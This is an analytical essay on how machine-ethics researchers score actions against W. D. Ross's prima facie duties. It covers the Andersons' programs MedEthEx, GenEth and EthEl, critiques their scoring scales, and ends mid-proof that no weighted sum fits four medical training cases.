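# Scoring Prima Facie Duties: How Machines Have Been Made to Compare Actions by Ross's Ethics

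## Ross's prima facie duties and the missing rule for conflicts

Prima facie duties are basic moral considerations, such as having made a promise or being able to help someone in trouble. Each one makes an act obligatory unless a weightier duty overrides it. The term comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), who held that there are several such duties, that they often conflict, and that no general rule settles which of them prevails. Since 2005, researchers in machine ethics, which tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways, have tried to supply such a rule. They give each action a number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and compare actions by those numbers. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what Ross claimed, mostly in a single chapter.

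### Duties that can lose

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, contrasted his view with two simpler ones. Immanuel Kant held that certain duties, such as promise-keeping and truth-telling, admit no exceptions in favour of duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross considered a case in which you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but by breaking the appointment you could prevent a serious accident or help its victims. He thought he would clearly be justified in breaking it, which counts against Kant. Moore's theory gives the right answer here but, Ross argued, for the wrong reason. Helping is right because it is "more of a duty" in the circumstances, not only because it produces more good. If keeping and breaking the promise would produce equal good, Ross would keep it without hesitating,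 a preference that Moore's theory cannot explain.

Ross called keeping a promise a prima facie duty, which it remains even when another duty outweighs it. An act is a prima facie duty when it is of a kind that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. A duty proper is what one ought to do, taking all the prima facie duties in the situation into account.

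Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" as soon as he introduced it. He thought "duty" was misleading because a prima facie duty is not a kind of duty, but something related to duty in a special way. "Prima facie" was more misleading, because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be mistaken. Ross meant an objective fact about the situation, one that arises from a single element of its nature, whereas duty proper arises from its whole nature. If you leave your friend waiting because another duty outweighs your promise, the promise still counts, which is why Ross thought you would feel some compunction and owe your friend some amends. He compared prima facie duties to forces. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move a certain way, but its actual movement depends on every force acting on it. He warned that the comparison goes no further, since a promise does not cause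 an act to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) says in more current language that each prima facie duty specifies a consideration that counts for or against an act.

Ross's first list has seven duties, and he claimed neither completeness nor finality for it:

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including implicit ones. You return a borrowed book on the day you said you would.
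- Reparation: making good a wrong you have done. You pay for the fence you damaged by driving carelessly.
- Gratitude: returning services. You help a friend move house who once helped you move.
- Justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not fit people's merit. You speak up when a bonus goes to the wrong colleague.
- Beneficence: making other people better off in virtue, intelligence or pleasure. You teach a neighbour's child to read.
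- Self-improvement: bettering your own virtue or intelligence. You work on your temper.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others. You refuse to pass on a rumour that could cost someone a job.

A few pages later, Ross shortened the list to five by arguing that justice and self-improvement both fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible. Other familiar duties combine several duties on the list. The duty to obey the law combines gratitude, fidelity and beneficence, and the duty not to lie combines fidelity and non-maleficence. Anyone who wants to score actions duty by duty must therefore first decide how to divide the list, since the same lie could lose points once or twice depending on the division.

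### A balance with no rule for striking it

The later dispute concerns two adjacent sentences in the chapter. In the first, Ross says that right acts are the ones that, of all those possible for the agent, have "the greatest balance of prima facie rightness" over prima facie wrongness. In the second, he writes that for comparing the stringency of duties, his word for their weight, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down".

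Read alone, the first sentence is nearly an algorithm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you list the acts open to you, find every respect in which each is prima facie right or prima facie wrong, weigh these against each other, and pick the act with the best balance. If *R* is an act's total prima facie rightness and *W* its total prima facie wrongness, the obvious next step is to compute *R* − *W* for each act and pick the act with the highest result. Ross used numbers himself when he argued against Moore, imagining a promise worth 1,000 units of good and a rival act worth 1,001.

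Ross's sentence about "balance" does not specify whether to subtract wrongness from rightness or divide rightness by wrongness. Suppose one act has 10 units of rightness and 6 of wrongness, and another has 3 and 1. The first act wins by subtraction, 4 to 2, but the second wins by ratio, 3 to about 1.7. Both methods presuppose a common unit for a broken promise and an unrelieved injury. In the second sentence, Ross rejects that unit, or at least denies that anyone can state a general rate of exchange.

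Better measurement would not have resolved Ross's difficulty. In an earlier passage, he argued that even if we could tell how far an act would benefit our benefactors and how far it would harm other people, which he thought we cannot, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that the act is right or wrong on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, which is beautiful in some respects and not in others. In his view, nobody judges a poem's beauty as a whole by reasoning from a list of its merits and defects. The scoring programme needs a rule for getting from scores to a verdict, and Ross denied that there is one.

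Ross probably did not contradict himself. In the first sentence he says what makes an act right, and in the second he addresses how anyone could find out which act that is. There can be a right act even if we have no rule for identifying it, just as a room can contain a heaviest object but no scales. Ross restates the balance formula a few pages after denying the rules, and he gives no sign of seeing any tension between them.

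Ross did make some general claims about the weight of duties. He held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, that the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are highly stringent, and that keeping a promise should normally come before benevolence unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, which defends Ross against the charge of giving no guidance, finds two ideas in these remarks. The first requires no ranking of duties. If you kill one person to save another, the life lost and the life saved roughly cancel out as far as beneficence goes, so the distinct duty not to harm decides the matter, whatever its weight. The second is that some duties are heavier by nature, though a lighter one can still prevail. On this reading, which seems right, Ross's position lies between a fixed ranking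 and pure case-by-case judgement, and is harder to program than either.

Ross leaves conflicts between duties to judgement. The agent studies the situation as fully as possible until he forms the considered opinion ("it is never more") that one duty is more incumbent than the rest. Ross thought we know the general principles as we know mathematical axioms, but never know for certain that a particular act is right, if only because any act will affect people in ways we cannot foresee. On how we decide in a particular case, he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception". He called this sense of our particular duty highly fallible, but the only guide we have. He thought that reflection makes us more likely to do what is right, and that we must be content with that.

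### The Andersons' case for a decision procedure

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, distinguish machine ethics from computer ethics, which has mostly dealt with how people use machines. Machine ethics is about how the machines themselves behave, so it requires ethical decisions that a computer can calculate, at least to some degree. Duties can conflict even in everyday tasks. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a care robot that promises to remind a woman in its care when her favourite show is on. They doubt that such a system could choose well when keeping the promise conflicts with a more important duty.

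The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson first programmed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the one theory that already resembled arithmetic. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the resulting program, Jeremy. It multiplies an estimate of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure, from 2 down to −2, by its likelihood, and adds up the products. The three gave up on the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. But they still used intensity, duration and the number of people affected to estimate how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, so the duty scores in this literature draw at least as much on Bentham as on Ross.

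Ross's list of duties appealed to Anderson and colleagues because it makes room for both consequences and obligations, but his way of settling conflicts between duties did not. They say a good theory of action should be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think Ross's theory can fail on all four counts because it lacks an objective decision procedure. One duty may make an action right while another makes the same action wrong, which they call inconsistent. The theory is incomplete and impractical because, without a single answer, we do not know what to do. It can also conflict with intuition, because a person can always declare that the duty favouring what he already wanted to do is the most important one present, and so endorse something most people would think wrong.

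Anderson and colleagues' charge that Ross's theory is inconsistent does not hold. They define an inconsistent theory as one that implies that the same action, in the same circumstances, is both right and wrong, and Ross's theory does not imply this. Ross says that one feature of an act can tend to make it right while another tends to make it wrong, but that whether the act is actually right depends on its whole nature. Conflicting prima facie duties therefore do not contradict each other. Anderson and colleagues accept this when they define a prima facie duty as one that a stronger duty can override, since a duty that can be overridden is not a final verdict. They may have meant that two people applying Ross's theory to the same case could reach opposite conclusions. That is true, but at most one of them would have weighed the duties correctly, and the theory itself would still be consistent.

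*More Right than Wrong* makes a better objection. It argues that Ross fails entirely to make sense of the relation between prima facie duty and duty proper, and recommends replacing duty proper with what we have *most* duty to do. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* replies to critics of this sort that Ross's view is clear and coherent, though his explanations are often misleading. Neither argument requires the duties themselves to contradict each other. The first paper's proposal is arguably more convenient for a programmer, since finding what we have most duty to do already involves comparing actions.

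Ross's formula explains what makes an act right in every case except ties, but it can fairly be called incomplete as a set of instructions because it gives no rule for settling conflicts between duties. Ross replied that his rivals were no better off, since a follower of Moore who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can only rely on an opinion about which is the greater good. This reply works against Moore but doesn't help someone writing software. Anderson and Anderson say that an appeal to intuition gives a machine nothing to follow.

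They think it serves people badly as well. In their example, you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, and as you are leaving a friend rings to say that her car has broken down, she needs a lift, and you owe her a favour. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all bear on the choice. Someone who dislikes cleaning gutters may well decide that gratitude weighs most. Anderson and Anderson are right that nothing in Ross prevents this except his demand for the fullest reflection. But a rule would only stop that person from adjusting the weights. They could still adjust the scores, by deciding that the promise was a casual one or the favour enormous. The Andersons' remedy also relies on intuition, since it takes its rule from ethicists' intuitions about particular cases, as Hooker and Kim (2018) object in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. A fixed rule does add a check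 across cases, because anyone who scores two situations alike has to accept the same answer in both.

### Four principles in place of seven duties

An early prototype of the Andersons and Armen, W.D., used all seven of Ross's duties. The medical systems that followed it used instead the list that Beauchamp and Childress (1979), in *Principles of biomedical ethics*, drew up for medicine, which has four principles:

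- respect for autonomy, which protects a patient's own informed and unpressured decisions
- nonmaleficence, or not harming the patient
- beneficence, or promoting the patient's welfare
- justice, or distributing the benefits and burdens of health care fairly

Anderson and colleagues give practical reasons for the switch. Four duties are easier to manage than seven, and one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health workers also usually have the facts needed to judge how strongly a duty applies. The team thought biomedical ethicists agreed with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields did, and they saw a pressing need for advice.

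Like Ross's seven duties, the four principles came without a rule for resolving conflicts. *Medical ethics*, an article introducing them to doctors, calls them prima facie commitments and says that they "do not provide ordered rules". The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* has the clinician weigh the competing duties in each case, as Ross did. But the four principles omit promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude, the three duties Ross considered very stringent. The medical systems therefore never had to handle the kind of obligation that had led Ross to break with Moore.

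Turning any list of duties into a procedure takes scores, a comparison rule and an output. Suppose, on a scale from −2 to +2, that keeping the appointment with your friend scores +1 for fidelity and −2 for beneficence, while stopping at the accident scores −1 and +2. Written in a fixed order of duties, these scores make two action vectors, (+1, −2) and (−1, +2). The result depends on the comparison rule. Adding up each vector favours stopping at the accident, while always putting fidelity first favours keeping the appointment. The output might be the one right act among all those available, which is what Ross meant by duty proper, or only the preferable act of a pair. The procedure that Anderson and colleagues built returns the preferable action "if any", so it can also return nothing.

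## What a satisfaction or violation score records

The duty scores in an action vector are positive for satisfaction and negative for violation, but they mean little until someone defines what counts as a +1 or a −2. Anderson and colleagues defined this for MedEthEx, a 2006 program that uses three of the four principles of medical ethics: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again intrudes on the patient's autonomy, but the refusal may not be fully autonomous. For Anderson and colleagues, a fully autonomous decision is based on a sufficient understanding of the illness and the consequences of forgoing treatment. It is also free of external constraints, such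 as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

Each score has a specific meaning in this dilemma:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely prevents severe harm | Likely improves the patient's quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision fully autonomous |
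| +1 | Likely prevents some harm | Likely improves it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision less than fully autonomous |
| 0 | Likely neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| −1 | Likely causes some preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely causes severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have improved it significantly | Not used |

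Autonomy is never scored 0, because it is always at stake in this dilemma, or −2, because the health worker never forces treatment on anyone.

### Four patients

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases. They based the verdicts on the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on the judgement of their own ethicist.

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication.
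2. A patient refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. He has heard false rumours that the drug is unsafe.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. Against clear evidence, he has convinced himself that he has no cancer.
4. A patient with a very large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery to remove it. After repeated rejection he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks that depression lies behind the refusal, and that surgery could vastly improve his life.

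The vectors below give nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy in that order.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept |
| 2. Virus | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try again |
| 4. Facial growth | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try again |

The virus case and the facial growth case differ only in how much good the treatment would do, and the verdict changes with it. A yes or no for each duty would not distinguish the two cases, so the program needs degrees of satisfaction and violation.

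On nonmaleficence and beneficence, the score for accepting is always the score for trying again with its sign reversed. Three facts therefore define a case: how much harm the treatment would avert (none, some or severe), how much it would improve the patient's life (not at all, somewhat or significantly), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. These facts can combine in 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways, which matches the number of possible cases that Anderson and colleagues count.

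### Features and duties in GenEth

MedEthEx starts with duties and ranges that its designers fixed in advance. GenEth, a later program that draws up ethical rules in conversation with an ethicist, starts with neither. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) bases duties on ethically relevant features of actions, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree to which a feature is present in an action (positive) or absent from it (negative). Each feature has a corresponding duty either to maximise it or to minimise it. The score for a duty to maximise is the feature's value, and the score for a duty to minimise is that value with its sign reversed. An action in which harm is present to degree 2 therefore scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.

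GenEth infers the direction of each duty from the ethicist's verdicts, sometimes wrongly. *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013), an earlier paper on the program, works through a dialogue about a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, the system must choose whether to notify an overseer. In one case the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right choice is not to notify. Because benefit is absent from the preferable action, the program proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit, which the user has to reject.

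The score ranges grow during the same dialogue. The user enters a second patient, whose debilitating symptoms the drug would eliminate, and for whom notifying is right. At that stage both cases have the same scores (+1 and −1 for benefit, −1 and +1 for autonomy) but opposite verdicts. The program reports a contradiction, and the user resolves it by widening the benefit scale to ±2. A third patient gives no answer when reminded. His case again matches an earlier one with the opposite verdict, so the user adds a feature, interaction with the patient.

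Adjusting scores until they fit the verdicts is not circular in this dialogue, because the stories already differed in the ways that the new numbers record. But the method corrects a score only when two verdicts clash, and the 2014 paper's driving examples suggest that implausible scores can otherwise go uncorrected. In one example, a driver has not begun to brake for a person in front of the car. In another, a driver brakes for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will run into the car. Leaving the driver in control scores −1 for preventing imminent harm to persons in the first example and −2 in the second. Presumably no one thought a rear-end collision was worse than running someone over, but the verdict in both examples is to take control, so the program had no contradiction to report.

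### What goes into one number

Because a MedEthEx score combines intensity, duration and the number of people affected, a month of mild pain and a day of severe pain may get the same score. Anderson and colleagues describe this combination as an initial simplification. The definitions express probability with the word "likely", so it is unclear how to score a refusal that carries a one-in-ten risk of death. In their 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the values of features without being features themselves, and leave them to other parts of the system, but a one-in-ten risk of death must still be converted into an integer.

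Hooker and Kim object to scoring a duty by the number of people affected. In their example, a company testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people benefit and beneficence scores 10,000, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh it. If only one stockholder benefits, −2 would be enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people gain. The objection applies to a procedure that adds scores up. The Andersons' learned rules instead set lower bounds on differentials, and a rule of that form can protect the manager however many people benefit. Capping beneficence at +2 would also limit the total, but then greatly helping one person would get the same score as greatly helping 10,000.

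The Andersons and their collaborators have produced scores in several ways. During MedEthEx's training, an ethicist picks one of five labels for each duty, from "very satisfied" through "not involved" to "very violated". A health worker using the finished program instead answers questions about the case, and a small flowchart for each duty converts the answers into a score.

A robot must update its scores as time passes. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe EthEl, a prototype on a small humanoid robot called Nao. An overseer enters when a patient should take a drug, the most harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable) and how many hours until that harm would occur, along with the same two facts about the expected benefit. The program raises or lowers the scores as the hours pass. *Do Machines Have Prima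 Facie Duties?* gives the example of a patient called Edith. When she is an hour late and in no danger, reminding her scores (0, 0, −1) and not reminding her scores (0, 0, +2). The score for reminding her later rises to (+1, +1, −1), and finally to (+2, +2, −1).

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "reminded" and "refused medication". A decision tree turns these into scores on seven duties for each of six possible actions. The project's ethicist supplied the examples used to build the tree, so the robot's scores, like MedEthEx's, are based on an ethicist's estimates. There is a separate dispute about whether ethicists are the right people to make these estimates.

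### Zero, and the duty not to injure

In MedEthEx, the scale for non-maleficence runs from severe violation up to +2, for preventing severe harm. One would expect it to stop at 0, because someone who injures nobody has complied completely with Ross's duty. Preventing harm is a different kind of achievement that fits more naturally under beneficence, like stopping to help at the accident in Ross's example. GenEth's terms make the oddity plainer. To satisfy the duty to minimise harm to degree +2, an action must have harm absent from it to degree 2, but if an action involves no harm, it is unclear how harm could be any more absent from it.

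A score of zero can mean that the duty has no bearing on the action, or that the action causes and prevents harm in about equal measure, as a drug might if it averted a stroke but caused serious bleeding. Ross would treat the harm prevented and the harm caused as separate elements of the act, one counting for it and one against, but a single score combines them before any weighing begins. The ethicists' use of zero also varies. In two of Anderson and Anderson's driving cases, one with a driver drifting in and out of the lane and the other with a driver speeding, there is no sign of anything to hit. Yet both actions being compared score +1 for preventing a collision in the drifting case and 0 in the speeding case.

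The best reply is that the zero point drops out. The learned rules look only at differentials, meaning one action's score on a duty minus the other action's score on the same duty. In the antibiotic case, trying again scores +2 for nonmaleficence and accepting scores −2. If you subtract 2 from both, the scale tops out at 0, as Ross's duty seems to require, and the scores become 0 and −4. The gap is still 4. On this view +2 is only a position on a ruler, and nobody has to explain what it would be to not-injure someone twice over. (Whether the steps on the ruler are equal is another question.)

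This reply works only if nobody uses the sign of a score, and Liao and colleagues do use it. In one of their situations, where a patient has refused medication, the robot's scores are as follows.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay ready | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
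| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses to warn the patient that it will notify an overseer. But when Liao and colleagues justify that choice with a formal system of arguments, they generally consider only actions that satisfy at least one duty and treat the rest as less preferable from the start. Warning qualifies because it scores +1 for minimising harm. If the designers lowered every score in the harm row by one, making the best possible score 0, no differential would change. Yet warning and notifying would then satisfy no duty and be excluded. Of the two remaining actions, charging and seeking a task, the rule selects seeking a task, so the robot would go and wait for its next job while the patient went without the medication.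 Removing the initial filter would fix the problem, since warning wins the pairwise comparisons with either set of scores.

### Harming and failing to prevent harm

If the doctor accepts the religious patient's refusal, the patient will probably die of his infection. MedEthEx scores accepting it as −2 for nonmaleficence, the score for an action that will likely *cause* severe preventable harm. The doctor did not cause the infection, but he would get the same −2 for injecting a fatal dose, because the scale goes no lower. The later robots' scores also treat failing to prevent harm as a violation. Anderson and Anderson's 2015 description of EthEl glosses nonmaleficence as "prevent harm", and ignoring a resident's distress violates it. In the table above, even charging the battery violates the duty to minimise harm, presumably because the robot could be dealing with the refused medication instead.

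One defence of Ross appeals to the separate duty not to harm to rule out killing one person to save another. MedEthEx's scale also counts letting the second person die as a severe preventable harm, so refraining from the killing violates nonmaleficence too, and the duty no longer gives a basis for choosing between the two options.

In all four training cases, the nonmaleficence score seems to track whether the patient will end up worse off than he is now, rather than whether someone harms him. The patients with the infection and with cancer will get worse. The patients with the virus and the facial growth will only miss an improvement, and their cases score 0 for nonmaleficence. Getting worse matters morally, but it is hard to separate from losing a benefit. In explaining the chemotherapy scores, Anderson and colleagues count the same few months under both duties, saying that the patient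 will be harmed by dying sooner and will also lose the chance of a somewhat longer life, which violates beneficence.

They also say that their learned rule supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence weigh more than violations of beneficence. The rule can't support that view, since none of the cases contains an action that injures anyone. At most, the rule suggests that letting a patient get worse is more serious than failing to make him better.

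The scoring has some justification, because a doctor who lets her own patient deteriorate comes closer to harming him than she would by letting a stranger deteriorate. The same goes for a robot whose job is to see that people take their medicine. Anderson and Anderson argue in the 2015 paper that correct ethical behaviour includes bringing about good states of affairs as well as refraining from certain acts, so a robot that only avoided forbidden acts would fall short. This is a good reason to give a robot a duty to prevent harm, but not to merge that duty with the duty not to cause harm. GenEth allows a better approach, because an ethicist can enter "harm caused by this action" and "harm this action fails to prevent" as separate features, though this adds a duty and more cases to judge. The merger matters little in MedEthEx's own dilemma, where neither option involves injuring the patient.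 It becomes risky when someone applies the rule to a dilemma where one option does, and Anderson and colleagues planned to try their rule on other dilemmas with the same three duties.

### Scores that depend on the other option

A −2 for beneficence in MedEthEx means that the *other* action would likely have improved the patient's life significantly. In the facial growth case, trying again scores +2 because surgery could transform the patient's life, and accepting scores −2 for the same reason, so this one benefit produces a differential of 4.

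This mostly affects only how the scores are recorded when there are two options, but it becomes a problem when there is a third. Suppose the doctor could also refer the patient for treatment of his depression, which would probably improve his life somewhat. Accepting the refusal then scores −1 for beneficence when compared with the referral and −2 when compared with trying again. The referral, when compared with trying again, fits the definition of +1 because it improves the patient's life somewhat, and also that of −2 because trying again would have improved it significantly. So accepting the refusal has no beneficence score of its own, and an action vector that includes such a score describes a pair of actions. Ross also compared the acts open to the agent, but only after asking what made each of them prima facie right or wrong.

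A simple repair is to measure every option from a common baseline, such as how the patient would fare without the treatment. In the facial growth case, trying again then scores +2 and accepting scores 0. In the virus case, the scores are +1 and 0. The differentials shrink from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, but keep their order. Adding a third option doesn't change the other options' scores. Accepting a refusal no longer counts as *violating* beneficence, but it was doubtful that it did anyway.

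The program in *GENETH* still gives +1 to one action and −1 to the other whenever a new duty comes up in the dialogue. The Andersons saw the problem with this mirroring, and they end the paper by planning to handle more than two actions without it. They also wanted to consider options that the agent could postpone. The driving cases of 2014 already break the pattern in places. When a driver steers round an object into a clear lane, for example, taking control and leaving the driver alone both score +1 for preventing a collision. By 2018 the eldercare robot had six actions with one vector each.

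Even there, the scores may partly reflect the alternatives. If charging the battery violates the duty to minimise harm only because the robot could be warning the patient, the violation should disappear when the robot can't warn anyone, say because its speaker has failed. None of the ten perceptions covers such a failure, so the decision tree would still give −1. The score would stay fixed only because the perceptions omit the change in what the robot can do.

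### Promises, favours and debts

MedEthEx's scores for harm and benefit reflect what will probably happen. Ross's duties of fidelity, gratitude and reparation depend on what has already happened, such as a promise you made, help you received or damage you did to a neighbour's fence. These duties are not among MedEthEx's three medical duties, so its scales give little idea of how to score them.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* considers the objection that nobody can put a number on goods like fidelity. Suppose John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 to make up for it. George has every reason to be offended, and a larger sum would not help, because John seems not to understand what friendship is. The paper replies that people may resist putting numbers on moral values in the same way that patients resist when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from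 1 to 10. With some urging, patients usually find a number or a range that satisfies them.

The comparison with pain helps up to a point. Most people would agree that missing a friend's wedding is a worse breach than arriving fifteen minutes late, and that paying for half the fence is better than paying nothing. These judgments are enough for a rough scale. John's mistake was to treat his lateness as a debt he could pay off with money, but we can grade a breach of friendship without putting a price on it. The wedding example is therefore a stronger objection to trading scores on one duty for scores on another than to scoring itself.

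A machine can also keep track of the past. Liao and colleagues' ten perceptions include whether the robot has reminded or warned the patient and whether the patient ignored the warning. One of the seven duties, to "maximize honor commitments", is close to fidelity, and reminding the patient yet again scores −1 on it. A designer could add a perception for "promised", which would at least let the care robot register its promise to announce its owner's favourite show. But "maximise" is an awkward word here, because fidelity is a duty to keep the promises you have made, while a duty to maximise kept promises might also require you to make many small promises just to keep them. The robot avoids this only because making a promise is not among its six actions.

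A harder problem is that a fidelity score has to reflect both how serious the promise was and how far the action keeps it. For beneficence, the size of the benefit covers both, since a larger benefit matters more and also satisfies the duty further. With promises, the two can vary separately. Turning up late for a solemn appointment and skipping a casual one altogether might both score −1, the first because the promise was serious but the breach slight, the second because the promise was minor but the breach complete. A designer could score only how far the action keeps the promise and leave its seriousness to the weight of the duty, but then fidelity would need a different weight for each promise. If the score includes the seriousness instead, the ethicist who assigns it has already done part of the weighing that the comparison rule was supposed to do.

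## Adding up weighted scores

The simplest way to choose an action from duty scores is to give each duty a fixed weight. You multiply an action's score on each duty by that duty's weight, add up the products, and choose the action with the highest total. If an action has scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and the duties have weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, its weighted sum is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

Keeping the appointment with your friend scored +1 for fidelity and −2 for beneficence, and stopping at the accident scored −1 and +2. If both duties have a weight of 1, the totals are −1 and +1, and you should stop. If fidelity has a weight of 3 instead, the totals are +1 and −1, and you should keep the appointment. The verdict changes when fidelity weighs exactly twice as much as beneficence. Doubling both weights doesn't change the verdict, so the weights act as an exchange rate that sets how many points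 on one duty make up for losing a point on the other. Ross said he could see no way to lay down such rates in general.

### Jeremy and W.D.

The Andersons and Armen used sums in both of their first programs. Jeremy, the utilitarian one, adds over people. For each person an action affects, the user picks a level, from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and says whether the effect is very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). An action's net pleasure is then

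(pleasure × likelihood for person 1) + (pleasure × likelihood for person 2) + …

and Jeremy shows the action with the greatest total, or all of them if there is a tie. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, recalled that utilitarianism was "ideally suited" to this treatment.

Even here, the numbers are more precise than the words they replace. Suppose one action is very likely to please someone somewhat (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and another is somewhat likely to please them very much (2 × 0.5 = 1.0). Jeremy picks the second. If "very pleasurable" were worth 1.5 instead of 2, the second would score 0.75 and lose. The result depends on the ratio between the two values, but a user who ticks the box for "very pleasurable" hasn't said that it is exactly twice as good as "somewhat pleasurable".

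W.D., which the Andersons and Armen built in 2005 and which shares Ross's initials, adds scores across duties instead of people. It multiplies an action's score on each of Ross's seven duties by the duty's weight and recommends the action with the highest total. Jeremy doesn't need such weights because it adds only pleasure. W.D. has to combine different things, such as kept promises and prevented injuries, and Ross didn't specify how much each should count. The program therefore started with provisional weights and revised them when an ethicist disagreed with its answer.

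The perceptron, a learning machine devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the 1950s, provides a simple rule for making such revisions. Whenever the right action does not score higher than the wrong one, you multiply the differentials in its favour by a small number and add the results to the weights. Suppose both duties weigh 1 and an ethicist says that you should have kept the appointment. The differentials in favour of keeping it are +2 for fidelity and −4 for beneficence. With a step of one tenth, the weights become 1.2 and 0.6, and the two actions tie. A second correction makes the weights 1.4 and 0.2, and keeping the appointment scores higher. If any set of weights fits all the verdicts, this rule will find one after a limited number of corrections.

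### A promise worth 1,000 units

In his chapter, Ross comes closest to a worked sum when he argues against Moore. He imagined a case where keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing, and the other consequences are equally good. Ross did not think it your duty to break the promise, and thought only a much greater disparity would justify doing so.

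Let beneficence weigh 1 and fidelity weigh *f*, and let keeping the promise score +1 for fidelity and breaking it −1. Keeping it totals 1,000 + *f* and breaking it totals 1,001 − *f*, so keeping it wins if *f* is greater than 0.5. Weights of 0.6 and 600 both fit Ross's verdict. But with a weight of 0.6, you may break the promise to produce 1,002 units, which is hardly a much greater disparity, while with a weight of 600 you must produce more than 2,200. Ross never says how much greater the disparity has to be, so his example sets a lower limit on the weight of fidelity but no upper limit.

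He also leaves open whether "greater" means a larger difference or a larger ratio. With a fixed weight of 50, the surplus must be more than 100 units, whatever the promise is worth. That is a tenth of the value of a promise worth 1,000 units, but ten times the value of one worth 10 and only a thousandth of the value of one worth 100,000. This seems backwards, since Ross thought that comparatively trivial promises were the ones that give way. A designer could make the fidelity score grow with the good that the promise would do, so that the required surplus is always a tenth of that good. But a promise that does nobody any good, such as one to a friend who has since died, would then have no weight.

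### Four verdicts that no weights fit

Anderson and colleagues soon gave up weighted sums. For MedEthEx they used inductive logic programming, which generalises logical rules from examples, partly because they judged linear weights not "sufficiently expressive" to capture how the duties relate. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) wrongly says that MedEthEx and the care robot EthEl choose the action with the greatest weighted sum, and that W.D. used logic programming too.

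Anderson and colleagues give their reason in one sentence and cite their earlier work on W.D. for support. The proof below uses only the scores they published for their four training cases, though the proof itself is not theirs. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Each differential is the preferable action's score minus the other action's score, and the weighted sum of each row must be greater than zero.

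| Case | Differentials | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | (−4, −4, +3) | 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b* |
| 2. Virus | (0, −2, +2) | *a* > *b* |
| 3. Chemotherapy | (+2, +2, −2) | *n* + *b* > *a* |
| 4. Facial growth | (0, +4, −2) | 2*b* > *a* |

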